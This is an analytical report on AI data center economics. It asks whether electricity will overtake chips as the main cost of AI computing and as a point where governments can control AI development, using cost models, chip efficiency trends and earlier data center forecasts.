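# Electricity and chips as the main cost of AI computing and as points of control

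## What is the argument that electricity will matter more than chips?

Compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, depends on specialized chips and the electricity that runs them. AI policy has so far focused mostly on chips, because they cost more than electricity and very few companies can make the best ones. Some people argue that chips will keep getting cheaper but electricity will not, so electricity will become the main cost of AI or the limit on how much of it anyone can run. Some of them conclude that governments wanting lasting control over AI development should focus on power supply.

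### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is an industrial building, or a campus of them, full of computers. The arithmetic happens in accelerators, which are chips built to perform huge numbers of operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for rendering images. Accelerators sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and memory, and the servers fill racks about the size of a fridge. A fast network connects the racks so that thousands of chips can act as one machine. Developers use these machines for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests.

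The chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed. In modern facilities, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates and passes the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, for the research group Epoch AI). The rest of the plant is power equipment: transformers that lower the grid's voltage, circuit breakers, and a backup supply for when the grid fails.

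Power is the rate of electricity use, measured in watts, and energy is the total used over time, measured in watt-hours. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. A server system with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws about 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. In a day it uses about 612,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), roughly as much as 21,000 average American households. Newer sites are far larger. Meta expects to open the first phase of one in early 2028 with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts (GW), according to Ostrovsky. One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

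Developers give the size of a data center in gigawatts because the grid must be able to deliver that much power at any moment. The electricity bill depends mainly on how much energy the site uses. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that all the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. That was about 1.5% of global electricity consumption, equal to a steady draw of about 47 gigawatts.

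Some of the electricity a data center buys never reaches a computer. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, a site takes in 120 kWh for every 100 kWh its computing equipment uses, and most of the other 20 goes to cooling or is lost in power conversion. Computing equipment includes memory, ordinary processors and network switches as well as accelerators, so PUE doesn't show how much power the accelerators alone use. Ostrovsky puts the chips' share of an AI data center's power at less than half.

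A data center's owner pays for chips once and uses them for years, but pays for electricity continually. To compare the two, accountants convert the purchase price into an annualized cost, which spreads the price over the asset's years of use and includes the cost of the money tied up in it. For a price P, a useful life of n years and a yearly cost of capital r, the annualized cost is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). At a 10% cost of capital, $1 million of servers that last five years cost about $264,000 a year, compared with $200,000 if the price is simply divided by five. A $1 million building that lasts twenty years costs about $117,000 a year. The short life of chips therefore increases their share of the annual bill, and electricity's share is for now much smaller.

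### Why chips became the object of control

Compute governance means overseeing or limiting AI development through the computing capacity it needs. Sastry and colleagues explain why it has usually focused on chips. Chips are physical objects, so large clusters of them are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, are harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chip production is also extremely concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia held more than 90% of the market for data center GPU designs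 when the paper appeared. A government with influence over one of these companies can affect supply worldwide, and American export controls on AI chips rely on such influence.

The same paper explains how this control could weaken. Controls work best when a given level of AI capability takes a great deal of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using it requires a large data center. Sastry and colleagues see long-run trends slowly weakening all three conditions, which leaves AI development "somewhat less governable" each year. Part of the reason is that compute is getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, doubled about every two years for the GPUs used in machine learning. If that pace held for a decade, computing power that costs $100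 million today would cost about $3 million. Better algorithms lower the cost further by getting the same result with fewer operations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the difficulty that a regulator has to monitor more and more compute as smaller amounts become enough for dangerous work.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) defends chip controls by arguing that efficiency gains also help whoever has the most compute. The largest developers should therefore stay ahead, and they can use their stronger models to build defenses against what smaller developers can do. This argument does not address the concern that more countries may learn to make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the opportunity to use controls built into chips will last only while advanced manufacturing stays concentrated,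 and that China is investing heavily to end its own dependence on other countries.

### The argument in four steps

If chips may not stay expensive and concentrated, it makes sense to look for another input that will. The case for electricity goes like this:

1. Chips keep getting cheaper per operation.
2. Electricity does not. As chips get cheaper it therefore becomes either the largest part of the cost of AI or the limit on how much AI computing there can be.
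3. The infrastructure that generates and delivers electricity is visible and slow to build.
4. Electricity supply is therefore a more durable control point than chips, a control point being a stage of supply at which an authority can observe, permit, limit or stop an activity.

Price history gives the second step some initial support. According to figures Ostrovsky presents, Americans paid roughly 15 to 20 cents per kWh, adjusted for inflation, from 2000 to 2024, while the price of computing collapsed. But a flat price per kWh does not mean a flat electricity cost per operation, because chips' energy efficiency, the number of operations they perform per unit of electricity, has also been improving.

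The second step joins two separate claims with "or", and many writers make only the one about limits. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits total output, whatever its share of the cost. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says that chips were the scarce input in the first phase of the AI race and that power may be in the next.

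Supporters can point out that a large data center is easy to see, since it can cover up to several football fields and needs permits and an allocation of power before it opens. Getting that power is slow, partly because of paperwork and partly because equipment takes time to manufacture. Before a large user or a power plant can join the grid, it has to go through interconnection, which is the study, approval and construction that the new connection requires. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes multi-year backlogs for transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of a Senate hearing on AI, Microsoft's president Brad Smith singles out a federal wetlands permit that takes 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine for the usual state and local permits. Some developers shorten the wait with on-site generation, which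 means producing power at the data center, with or without a grid connection.

The policy conclusion is usually weaker than the fourth step's claim that electricity will outlast chips as a means of control. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) calls energy supply "a key lever for policymakers" because governments already approve, restrict or modify energy projects. An analysis from CEPA, another policy institute, lists energy permitting and transmission among the crucial levers, alongside chip packaging, memory and export controls. Both treat electricity as an additional point of control.

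### Sam Altman's version

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the strongest version of the claim about cost at the same hearing, on May 8, 2025, when Senator Ted Budd asked him how federal policy could encourage AI development in the United States. According to Lima-Strong, Altman answered that robots will eventually make chips and network equipment more and more cheaply, "but an electron is an electron". Eventually, he said, "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy", and the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI. He could think of no more important long-term investment for the country than energy. The remark was not in his prepared text, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), which lists energy together with chips, training data and supercomputers as things AI needs more of, and says that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about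 tenfold every 12 months.

A month later, Altman described the mechanism at more length in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog. He imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then run the whole supply chain, from mining and trucking to factory work, and produce more robots, which build more chip factories and data centers. As this automation proceeds, he writes, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity".

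Altman doesn't explain the economics, but his reasoning is presumably something like this. The price of an accelerator today covers engineers, factory staff, the machines in the factory and the people who built those machines, with a profit at each stage. If machines did all the work and were themselves built by machines, the price would no longer include wages at any stage. Energy would still be a cost, because the robots, the factories and the finished chip all run on it. For the price to fall to the cost of energy, the charges for raw materials, land and profit would also have to shrink, and Altman discusses none of these. He also gives no date, and writes "eventually" in both texts.

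Altman drew a conclusion about investment, and other people made the inference about control. He told the same senators that a European-style system of prior government approval for AI would be "disastrous". He also has a stake in energy, and at the hearing he mentioned his work with Helion, a company developing fusion power.

In October 2025, Altman made a different claim, about a current shortage. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why the industry does not simply make more GPUs, he replied, "Because we need to make more electrons" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). This could be true even if electricity is only a few percent of the cost of AI computing, and it could stop being true long before robots build any chip factories.

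### Largest cost, binding constraint, best control point

A business's largest cost, the limit on its output and the means of controlling it can be three different things. In a bakery, for example, most of the money may go on wages while the oven limits how much bread it can sell. If the oven, bought second-hand for very little, can bake only 200 loaves a night, another baker or more flour would not increase output. The town controls the bakery through its kitchen license. The license costs almost nothing and any clean kitchen can get one, but an inspector can visit, record what she finds and close the bakery the same afternoon.

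Wages are the bakery's largest cost, the oven is its binding constraint, and the license is the best control point. These are three different things, so identifying one doesn't identify the others. They can also change separately. If the owner buys a second oven, the number of bakers may become the limit, while wages remain the largest cost and the inspector's power stays the same.

Scarcity tends to raise prices, so a scarce input can become a large cost. This may not happen where a regulator sets the price, as with much grid electricity, because buyers then wait in line instead of bidding more. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes a similar situation, in which data center developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about what it costs, and the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own. If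 that is right, electricity limits these companies even though the chips cost more.

Even if Altman is right that energy will make up nearly the whole cost of AI some decades from now, a large electricity bill would not give governments control either. In the conversation with Cowen, he expected solar power and fusion to dominate supply by then. If robots can install solar panels cheaply in any country, a developer who dislikes one government's conditions can generate the power somewhere else.

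## How much of the cost of AI computing is electricity now?

Electricity accounts for about 7% of the yearly cost of a large American AI data center, according to the most detailed public model. Other estimates range from about 5% to 16%, mainly because analysts assume different electricity prices and differ on which other costs to include. Counting the equipment that delivers the power and removes the heat as a power cost raises the share to between 15% and 20%, or more where electricity is expensive.

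### A one-gigawatt data center

Epoch AI's *Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership...* (Michael and Cottier, 2026) models a typical site with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned and run by a big US cloud company and powered entirely from the grid. The servers are Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 GPUs each. Such a site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run.

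Most of the running cost is electricity, which Epoch AI calculates from four numbers. The computing equipment can draw at most 1 GW. On average it draws 71% of that, and a PUE of 1.14 adds the power for cooling and conversion losses. The price is 8.34 cents per kWh, an average of 2024 industrial prices weighted toward the states with the most data center projects. With 8,760 hours in a year, the bill is:

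1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,090 GWh, or 7.1 billion kWh

7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

To compare this with the $38 billion construction cost, Epoch AI converts that to an annual cost. It multiplies the price of the servers and network equipment, which have shorter lives, by 0.24, and the price of the building and its electrical and cooling systems by 0.13. The whole site then costs about $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity is 7%.

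| Part of the yearly cost | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5.1 | 60% |
| Network equipment | 0.7 | 8% |
| Building, electrical systems and cooling equipment | 1.8 | 21% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |
| Labor, maintenance, taxes and land | 0.3 | 4% |

Epoch AI gives the total and the servers' share, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) restates the operating costs line by line. The split between network equipment and the building is inferred from the total and the two factors, so those two rows are approximate.

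The site's annual cost and electricity's share of it depend heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI calculates that if the computing equipment lasted only three years, the site would cost about $13 billion a year, and electricity would be less than 5% of that. With a seven-year life, the total would be about $7 billion a year and electricity's share a little over 8%. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that accelerators last five years and tests four years as an alternative.

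Electricity's share of the cost also depends on how heavily the chips are used, because an idle chip costs as much to own as a busy one but uses less power. In their main scenario for 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80% of their maximum computing capability during training but only 20% during inference. A data center that mostly answers users' requests may therefore spend less on electricity than Epoch AI's example while paying for just as many chips. A site that ran at full power all year would pay about $0.83 billion for electricity, or 9.5% of its total cost.

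### Other estimates

Young Liu, the chairman of the Taiwanese server maker Foxconn, has given a much higher figure for electricity. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports his estimates for a 1 GW site with Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows the GB200. Liu said that the site would cost up to $47 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power, and that its hardware would lose six times the yearly power cost in value each year. Electricity would then be 14% of the combined yearly cost of power and depreciation.

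Almost all of the gap comes from the electricity bill. A site that draws a full gigawatt every hour of the year at about 15 cents per kWh pays $1.3 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein used that price and reached the same bill. At Epoch AI's price and utilization, Liu's site would pay between $0.5 and $0.6 billion, and electricity would fall to 6% or 7% of the two costs. Epoch AI's site would spend 16% of its budget on electricity if it paid 15 cents and ran at full power all year. Few sites do that, so 16% is better read as a high case than as a typical one.

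In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that a single GB200 rack costs $4.5 million to build and $190,000 a year to run. The construction cost includes the rack's share of the land, building, power and cooling systems, and electricity makes up $105,000 of the annual running cost. Annualizing the construction costs with Epoch AI's factors and adding the running cost gives a total of about $1.1 million a year, of which electricity is between 9% and 10%.

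Electricity is an even smaller share of what customers pay. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud companies' list prices for a rack of this kind in October 2025 were $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so electricity was less than 2% of the price. Large customers negotiate discounts, but these would have to be enormous to make electricity a major part of what they pay.

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that electricity takes less than 5% of the revenue of a 100-megawatt American data center under its main assumptions, and generally less than 10%. It also cites an estimate by the investment firm New Street Research that annual depreciation of chips and servers is about seven times the annual cost of electricity, even though New Street assumes a higher power cost than the paper does. In the paper's model,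 doubling the electricity price would reduce the data center's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $440 million, which is less than the owner would lose by opening a year late.

Cheap electricity has little effect on where a data center is cheapest overall. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares a 100-megawatt site in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates. Energy is cheaper in the United States, but total costs are about the same, partly because construction is more expensive there. The comparison is provisional because nobody had built a site of that size in the UAE at the time.

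### Electricity in the cost of a model

Developers often think about the cost of training a model rather than the cost of running a building. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours of work by H100 chips and 310 GWh of electricity, and cost $490 million. To estimate the electricity, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts by 2.03 for the other hardware, by a PUE of 1.2, and by three-quarters because chips in training draw less than their maximum on average. The result is about 1.3 kWh for each hour a chip works.

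Epoch AI reached the $490 million in two ways. It multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and it separately added the value the chips lost during training to the cost of the electricity, at 8 to 20 cents per kWh. At those prices, the electricity cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total. That is 10 to 25 cents of electricity for each hour on an H100, which rented for about $2.

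The shares were similar for earlier models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers models released up to the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of energy and hardware for the final training run. Accelerators made up 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the connections between servers 17%. These figures leave out the building, its maintenance and the people who run it, so energy's share of a full data center bill would have been lower.

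Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4, by adding the cost of experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. This lowered energy's share to between 2% and 6%, while staff accounted for 29% to 49%. A company that develops AI therefore spends a smaller share of its money on electricity than a company that only rents out computers.

### Adding the power equipment

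Power cost, narrowly defined, is the electricity bill. A broader definition adds the equipment the owner has to buy before the site can use electricity: transformers, switching equipment, batteries, backup generators, cooling systems and often a substation to connect to high-voltage lines.

Published construction costs are hard to compare because a gigawatt can refer to different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land and construction labor. For the same kind of building, it also gives a cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. The second figure is lower because network equipment, cooling and losses use some of that gigawatt, so the site holds fewer servers. The $38 billion in the worked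 example lies between the two because it is the cost per gigawatt for all computing equipment, including network switches.

In Bernstein's breakdown of a total cost of $35 billion per gigawatt, power equipment accounts for about $5.3 billion. Generators and turbines make up about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, and backup battery systems 4%. Cooling takes another 4%, or $1.4 billion. Multiplying these costs by Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 gives a yearly cost to add to the electricity bill in the worked example.

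| What counts as a power cost | Billions of dollars a year | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | 0.6 | 7% |
| Electricity, generators, transformers and battery backup | 1.3 | 15% |
| The same plus cooling equipment | 1.5 | 17% |
| Electricity and everything in construction except computing hardware | 2.4 | 28% |

The last row is an upper limit, since it includes walls and roofs. The true figure is probably somewhat above 17%, because Bernstein puts all mechanical and electrical systems at nearly a third of construction costs, and the items it names add up to much less. If that whole third counted as part of the power side, the power side would be about a quarter of the yearly cost. Carpinelli and colleagues attribute more of the construction cost to cooling and less to electrical systems, but their figures give a similar share, about 20%. At Bernstein's electricity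 price of 15 cents, and with the site running at full power, all these shares would be roughly seven to nine percentage points higher.

The price of grid electricity already includes the utility's power plants and lines, so adding the cost of on-site generators can count some costs twice. Backup generators are an extra expense on top of the grid price, but a turbine that supplies the site every day replaces part of the grid bill with the cost of the turbine and its fuel. Bernstein's 6% covers both generators and turbines, so adding all of it to a full grid bill may overstate the total a little.

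The narrow definition is the better test of Altman's claim that the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy. Automation could make an electrical transformer cheaper for the same reasons it could make a chip cheaper, since both are manufactured. The broad definition is more useful to someone planning a data center, who must buy the transformer to run the chips.

Even on the broad definition, chips cost far more. GPUs alone account for 39% of Bernstein's figure for construction cost. Nvidia's gross profit, which is its sales minus the cost of making its products, is about 29% of the total, or around $10 billion per gigawatt. That is nearly twice the combined cost of the generators, transformers and battery systems. Annualized in the same way as other server costs, Nvidia's profit is about $2.4 billion a year, four times the electricity bill. A large fall in chip prices would therefore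 raise electricity's share considerably.

### Cooling, and the power that reaches the chips

The cost of cooling includes both the equipment and the electricity to run it. The equipment accounts for 4% of construction costs in Bernstein's breakdown and 8% in Carpinelli and colleagues', or roughly $0.2 to $0.4 billion a year for the site in the worked example. The electricity for cooling is part of the PUE. At a PUE of 1.14, about 12% of the power entering the site never reaches the computing equipment, which costs about $73 million a year. Even a cooling system that used no power would therefore cut the site's total cost by less than 1%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that climate has a similarly small effect, since the extra cooling needed in a hot country lowers the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data center by about $60 million compared with one in Finland.

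The owner must also install transformers and chillers big enough for peak demand, which helps explain why this equipment adds about as much to the yearly cost as the electricity itself. For sites at full load, Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.14, so a data center with 1 GW of computing equipment needs 1.4 GW at its peak, although it draws an average of only 0.8 GW over the year.

Much of the power that reaches the computing equipment goes to parts other than the accelerators. According to Epoch AI, a GB200 server draws 1.53 watts for every watt its GPUs use. Network switches and other equipment outside the servers raise the total by a factor of 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses raise it by a further factor of 1.4 at peak. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts at peak for every watt the GPUs use. Of every 100 watts entering the site, about 41 reach the GPUs, 30 go to other computing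 equipment and 29 go to cooling, lighting and losses.

PUE is lower on average over a whole year, so the GPUs' share is closer to half. At that share, electricity for the GPUs alone costs about $0.3 billion a year in the worked example, while the servers that contain them cost $5.1 billion.

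## Would cheaper chips make electricity the largest cost?

Cheaper chips would raise electricity's share of the cost of AI computing only if the hardware cost of each operation fell faster than its energy cost. Both are now falling at similar rates. If that continued for ten years, electricity would rise from 7% of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site to about 10%. Even free chips would not make electricity the largest cost there, because the building and its power and cooling equipment cost about three times as much as the electricity.

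### What has to happen for the share to rise

Each operation has an energy cost and a hardware cost:

energy cost per operation = electricity price × PUE × energy per operation

hardware cost per operation = annualized hardware cost ÷ operations per year

Electricity's share of the combined cost of energy and hardware is the energy cost divided by the total. If energy costs 1 unit and hardware costs 9, the share is 10%. A new generation of chips that halves both costs leaves the share at 10%. Halving only the hardware cost raises it to 18% (1 ÷ 5.5), and halving only the energy cost lowers it to about 5%.

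The same condition is easier to apply as a price per watt. A chip's yearly electricity bill depends on how many watts it draws and for how many hours. If a new chip has the same price and power draw as the old one but runs twice as fast, each operation costs half as much, and electricity's share of the cost doesn't change. For a given electricity price and pattern of use, that share rises only when hardware gets cheaper per watt. In Epoch AI's model, servers and network equipment for 1 GW cost $5.8 billion a year. Dividing by the model's annualizing factor of 0.24 gives a purchase price of about $24 billion, or $24 per watt.

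### Current trends

AI chips' price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026. Energy efficiency has been improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Hardware cost per operation is therefore falling slightly faster than energy cost, so the ratio of electricity cost to hardware cost rises about 6% a year (1.49 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 1.06).

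At the one-gigawatt site, electricity now costs about a tenth as much as the computing hardware. The table shows how long it would take for the two costs to become equal if energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year and the price of electricity rose only with inflation.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Yearly change in the ratio of electricity to hardware cost | Years until the two are equal |
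|---|---|---|
| 30% (an earlier Epoch AI estimate) | −7% | Never |
| 36% (low end of the current range) | −3% | Never |
| 49% (current estimate) | +6% | 37 |
| 66% (high end of the current range) | +19% | 13 |

The range of 36% to 66% is Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval. It is wide because the estimate rests on only twelve quarters of sales and progress was uneven. Price-performance hardly improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. The 30% figure comes from Epoch AI's announcement of its hardware database and describes leading chips over a longer period.

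The efficiency figure is less reliable than the price-performance figure. It comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a short note that predates the wide use of Blackwell chips and gives no uncertainty range. It also tracks the best chips available, while the price-performance figure averages over everything customers bought. If efficiency were improving by 30% a year, electricity and hardware would cost the same after 17 years instead of 37. The data don't show whether the ratio of electricity cost to hardware cost is rising slowly or not at all, but a rapid rise looks unlikely.

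At the central rates, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much computing performance after ten years. A site of the same size would then spend about $3.1 billion a year on computing hardware instead of $5.8 billion, and electricity would be about 10% of its total cost. In *Bitcoin's future carbon footprint*, Qin, Klaaßen and colleagues (2020) calculated that electricity's share of the cost of owning and running older hardware also stayed within a range, moving up and down across successive generations of ordinary processors and GPUs.

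### Break-even points

The price of electricity would have to rise from 8.34 cents to about 72 cents per kWh for the one-gigawatt site's annual electricity bill to match the $5.1 billion annual cost of its servers. The bill would match the cost of servers and network equipment together at about 82 cents per kWh, and would make up half of the site's total cost at about $1.10 per kWh.

If the electricity price stayed the same, the price of computing hardware would have to fall by 90%, from $24 to about $2.50 per watt, for hardware to cost the same as electricity. Even then, the building and its equipment would cost more than electricity, at $1.8 billion a year compared with $0.59 billion.

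If all the servers and network equipment were free, the site would cost about $2.7 billion a year, and electricity would be 22% of that. Electricity would cost more than the building and its equipment only if its price were above 26 cents per kWh. If just the GPUs were free, electricity's share would be about 11%, since the owner would still have to buy memory, ordinary processors and network switches.

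The answer changes if power costs include the equipment that delivers electricity and removes heat, which costs about $1.5 billion a year on Bernstein's figures. This equipment and the electricity bill would together make up about three-quarters of the cost of a site with free computing hardware. Altman's prediction is much closer to true in this broader sense, though most of the money would go on manufactured equipment.

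### What could raise the share

Nvidia keeps about 70% of the price of a GPU as gross profit. If competition removed all of it, the site's yearly cost would fall from $8.5 billion to about $6.1 billion, and electricity's share would rise to 10%. But a chip designer could not survive without gross profit, which also pays for its research. A more realistic case, also from Bernstein, is a site built with custom chips, whose designers take margins of around 50%. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, this would cut construction costs by about 19%, which would put electricity's share at about 9%.

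Some companies already avoid much of Nvidia's markup. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what customers pay for it. Electricity is probably a somewhat larger share of Google's costs than of its competitors', though still far from the largest cost.

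Owners retire working chips because newer ones do more computing for the same money and power. If chips improved more slowly, owners would keep them longer and spread the purchase price over more years. But the seven-year life that Epoch AI tested raises electricity's share of the cost only slightly. Even if computing hardware lasted as long as the building, so that the factor of 0.13 applied to both, the site would cost about $5.8 billion a year, and electricity would be 10% of that.

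**Automated chip production.** Robots could in principle bring about the 90% fall in hardware prices. Cheaper chips wouldn't reduce the cost of the building, so Altman's prediction also requires robots to make everything else in the data center cheaply. For electricity to be half of the total, all other costs combined would have to fall by about 93% while the price of electricity stayed the same. That is hard to imagine, because much of the price of electricity pays for turbines, solar panels, transformers and power lines, and robots that can build a chip factory can presumably build those too. Gas plants would still have to buy fuel, but solar farms would not.

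If energy per operation stopped falling while price-performance kept growing by 49% a year, electricity would cost as much as the computing hardware in less than six years. But price-performance has grown largely because each chip does far more computation. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as much computation. Without better efficiency, a chip that much faster would need far more power, so a stall in efficiency would probably slow price-performance too.

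Physics leaves a lot of room for chips to become more energy-efficient. Erasing one bit of information takes at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that a modern logic gate uses between a thousand and a million times that much energy each time it switches. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing that gap would take 20 to 41 years. This is an upper bound on how long gates could keep improving at that rate, because engineers may run into practical obstacles much sooner. Chips also use energy to move data, which this calculation doesn't cover.

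If electricity cost 15 cents per kWh, close to twice the price in Epoch AI's model, it would make up 12% of the site's cost. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that electricity for all American AI computing in 2028 would cost roughly $23 billion, using a high projection of 326 terawatt-hours and a price of 7 cents per kWh. That much electricity would run about 46 sites like the one Epoch AI modeled, which together would cost about $390 billion a year. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the industry's total costs by less than a tenth.

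The next table applies these changes to the one-gigawatt site, separately and together.

| Change | Total, billions of dollars a year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 7% |
| Nvidia makes no gross profit | 6.1 | 10% |
| Computing hardware lasts as long as the building | 5.8 | 10% |
| Electricity costs 15 cents per kWh | 9.0 | 12% |
| All three | 5.0 | 21% |
| Free computing hardware, electricity at 8.34 cents | 2.7 | 22% |
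| Free computing hardware, electricity at 15 cents | 3.2 | 34% |

Some of these changes are more likely on long AI timelines, where AI able to do most human work is still decades away. Competitors would have time to reduce Nvidia's margins, and chip progress would have time to slow, so chips would stay in use longer and could stop becoming more efficient. Long timelines would delay automated chip production, however, because it depends on very capable AI and robots. They would also do little to raise the price of power, since utilities would have decades to respond to a shortage. Someone with long timelines should therefore expect electricity to take a larger share of the cost than it does now, perhaps 10% to 20%, but has no strong reason to expect it to become the largest cost.

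### The forecasts of 2005 and 2007

Engineers predicted twenty years ago that electricity would soon cost more than computers. Luiz André Barroso, who led the design of Google's computing platforms, gave an example in *The Price of Performance* (ACM Queue, 2005). A typical server cost $3,000 and drew 200 watts on average, which cooling and losses in power delivery doubled to 400 watts. At 9 cents per kWh, four years of electricity cost about $1,260, more than 40% of the server's price.

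Barroso expected electricity's share of the cost to rise because, over three generations of Google's servers, performance per dollar had gone up while performance per watt had stayed roughly flat. If performance per watt remained flat and power use grew by 50% a year, the electricity for a server would cost more than the server itself in just over two years. At 20% a year, it would take less than five. He imagined a power company giving away computers to anyone who signed a long-term electricity contract.

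The forecast was conditional, and Barroso described a way to keep it from coming true. Chipmakers were starting to put several simple processor cores on one chip instead of making a single core more complex. AMD's first dual-core server chip did about 1.8 times as much work as the single-core version for less than 7% more power. Barroso thought adding cores would help for only two or three generations.

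Christian Belady made a firmer prediction in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling in 2007. His example was a $4,000 server that drew 500 watts in a data center with a PUE of 2.0. Three years of electricity at 10 cents per kWh cost $2,628, and the server's share of the power and cooling equipment cost another $3,300. He forecast that energy alone would cost more than servers in 2008, and that energy and infrastructure together would make up 75% of data center costs by 2014.

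Belady's data also met the condition. Over eight years, performance per dollar had grown 75-fold and performance per watt only 16-fold, so the ratio of energy cost to hardware cost had risen almost fivefold, or about 21% a year, compared with about 6% for AI chips now. Belady's server also cost only $8 per watt, a third of what the computing equipment in Epoch AI's site costs.

James Hamilton, then an engineer at Microsoft, tested the popular claim that power was already a data center's largest cost. In *Cost of Power in Large-Scale Data Centers*, a post on his blog Perspectives, he converted every cost of a center with about 50,000 servers into a monthly charge, spreading the price of servers over three years and the price of power and cooling equipment over fifteen. Servers came to about $3 million a month, power and cooling equipment to $1.3 million, and electricity to $1 million. But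 Hamilton thought that electricity and the power and cooling equipment together would soon cost more than servers, if they did not already.

Two years later, at Amazon, he updated the model in *Overall Data Center Costs*, and servers were still the largest cost. The computers at a site with 46,000 servers now needed 8 megawatts, compared with 15 megawatts for 50,000 servers in the earlier model, so the power per server had fallen by about 40%. Cooling had also improved. The new model used a PUE of 1.45, while Google was reporting less than 1.2 across its data centers. Miller (2010), in *Hamilton*, gives the total cost as about $3.5 million a month, down from about $5.6 million in the earlier model.

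Belady had assumed that power per server would keep rising as an industry projection had forecast, and that PUE would stay at 2.0. Both assumptions proved wrong, partly because the rising cost of power gave companies a reason to use less of it. Hamilton wrote that he spent perhaps most of his time on power efficiency. He told a reader about a case in which replacing 350-watt servers with slightly faster 160-watt ones was cheaper than keeping the old ones running. High electricity costs can therefore lead owners to spend more on hardware, which limits how far electricity's share of the total cost can rise.

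### Bitcoin mining

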